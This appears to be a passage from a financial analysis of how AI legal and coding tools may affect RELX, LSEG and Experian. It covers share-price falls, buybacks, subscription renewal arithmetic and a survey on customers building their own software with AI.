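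RELX had not reported worse trading between April and July, so something else probably caused that fall. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal on 12 May, and by July analysts were asking about Claude for Science. Either might have worried investors, but comparing two market values three months apart doesn't show whether a particular release caused the fall. The February drops are still the best-documented ones after Anthropic releases.

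Packer said in July that RELX also faced a proposal by the American government to stop researchers from using federal grants to pay for journal subscriptions and publication charges. Luff saw no reason why RELX could not adapt, as it had to earlier policy changes. If investors sold the shares because of the proposal, that selling was unrelated to legal AI.

Buybacks explain some of the recovery in the share prices. RELX spent £1,750m on its own shares in the first half, which reduced the number in issue by about 4 per cent. As a result, its earnings per share rose 11 per cent while its adjusted net profit rose 7 per cent, both at constant exchange rates.

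RELX borrowed part of the money for its larger buyback. Its net debt rose from £7.2bn in December to £8.7bn in June, and Luff said RELX had expected the buyback to move its debt higher within its target range. LSEG had spent £2.6bn on buybacks by October and planned to finish its £3bn programme by February 2027.

AI-related shares also fell across the market later in the year, but those falls need a different explanation. In February, investors sold companies that they thought AI would harm. If they sell AI companies because they doubt that spending on AI will be profitable, RELX might even benefit, because its new competitors would find it harder to raise money. A broad sell-off can still lower most share prices for a while, so a price from late in the year, such as Experian's, reflects market sentiment as well as the company's prospects. Experian's average purchase price rose 8 per cent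 between 23 and 26 November alone.

RELX's earnings multiple had recovered less than its share price. The company earned about 134p a share in the year to June, so at 2,900p investors were paying about 22 times earnings. The multiple had been about 30 during 2025, 20 the day before the fall on 3 February, and 17 after it.

### Why good results have not ended the argument

Subscriptions delay the effect of lost business on a company's results. They provide 85 per cent of revenue in RELX's Legal division and 78 per cent in its scientific division, according to RELX's *Scientific, Technical & Medical* (2026).

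A serious loss of bargaining power at Legal could look like a modest slowdown at first. Suppose its subscriptions last three years and a third come up for renewal each year, though the real contracts vary in length. If every customer negotiated 10 per cent off at renewal, Legal's yearly revenue would be 2.8 per cent lower after the first round of renewals (85 per cent × one-third × 10 per cent). Growth of 10 per cent would become about 7 per cent, which RELX would still call strong. After three years the discounts would have reduced revenue by 8.5 per cent.

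Discounts on that scale should already have begun to slow Legal's growth, unless new sales made up for them. Growth instead rose from 9 to 10 per cent, which is fairly good evidence that law firms did not get large price cuts in 2026. It is poor evidence about 2030, when AI tools will presumably be better and firms will have had longer to test them.

Before the plugin's release, LSEG had also secured some of its growth for the next few years, because its £1.9bn of long contracts from late 2025 rise in value over time, according to *LSEG is 'More Valuable in an AI World'* (Basar, 2026). But most subscription revenue in Data & Analytics comes from shorter agreements, so the division's growth is a more useful early test.

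RELX's half-year revenue was 0.8 per cent below analysts' forecast. The fall in its share price on 3 February implied slower growth, which would reduce its third-year cash flow by 1.6 per cent, about twice the revenue shortfall. The early stages of such a slowdown would therefore be easy to miss.

Analysts still thought the shares were worth more than their market price after the half-year and nine-month figures. In August, Bowman reported an average fair-value estimate above £33 a share, and the headline of an October note by Rob Hales, listed in Morningstar's *RELX*, called the shares "deeply undervalued". Bowman also expected worries about AI to persist, and said customers short of money might try to reduce their subscription fees. Koopman wrote that the longer-term threat from AI rivals had yet to be tested.

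### Are customers building software instead of buying it?

Customers could also hurt these companies by using AI to write their own tools. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June 2026, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI coding agents. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) discusses the result alongside other evidence on whether customers are replacing paid software.

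The figure covers very different decisions. A company that wrote its own tool for merging PDF files counts the same as one that replaced a large financial system. Malo and colleagues relied on respondents' accounts of their own behaviour, had no purchase records to check them against, and did not know how much spending was lost or whether the home-made tools worked reliably. LSEG and RELX would notice a cancelled subscription much sooner than a decision not to buy something new.

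Wider market data did not show customers abandoning paid software. Purchased software's share of American investment rose, and so did installations of the commercial programs that the researchers tracked. The survey and the market data can both be right if customers are building small tools while spending more overall. Or the survey may have picked up an early change that will appear in the totals later, the possibility that concerned Malo and colleagues most.

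They describe the decision as a comparison of costs over the life of the software. In simplified form, a customer has reason to build if:

**writing + checking + switching + running and upkeep + expected cost of failure < price of buying + integration and administration + cost of being locked in**

They also allow for things that are hard to price, such as control and trust.

In an invented example, a legal department can buy contract-review software for £30,000 a year, or £90,000 over three years. Building its own would cost £15,000 to write, £20,000 to check, £5,000 to switch over and £18,000 a year to run. That comes to £94,000 over three years, so buying is slightly cheaper. If an AI agent halves the cost of writing the software, the total drops to £86,500 and building becomes cheaper. But if there is also a one in ten chance of a mistake costing £100,000, the expected cost of building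 rises by £10,000 and buying is cheaper again.

Cheaper code is therefore only one factor in deciding what to build. Malo and colleagues expect narrow, self-contained tasks to become worth building before large or heavily regulated systems do. Anthropic's legal plugin handles such tasks, and some of LSEG's charts and Experian's decision tools might follow. Customers cannot, however, create price histories or credit records by writing code.

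Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions, is one example of an information service that people abandoned very quickly. Questions peaked at 207,000 in a single month in 2014. In September 2026 programmers posted 986, according to Malo and colleagues, 99.1 per cent below the 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI was not the only cause. Stack Overflow is also a free public site, so its users could leave without waiting for a contract to end.
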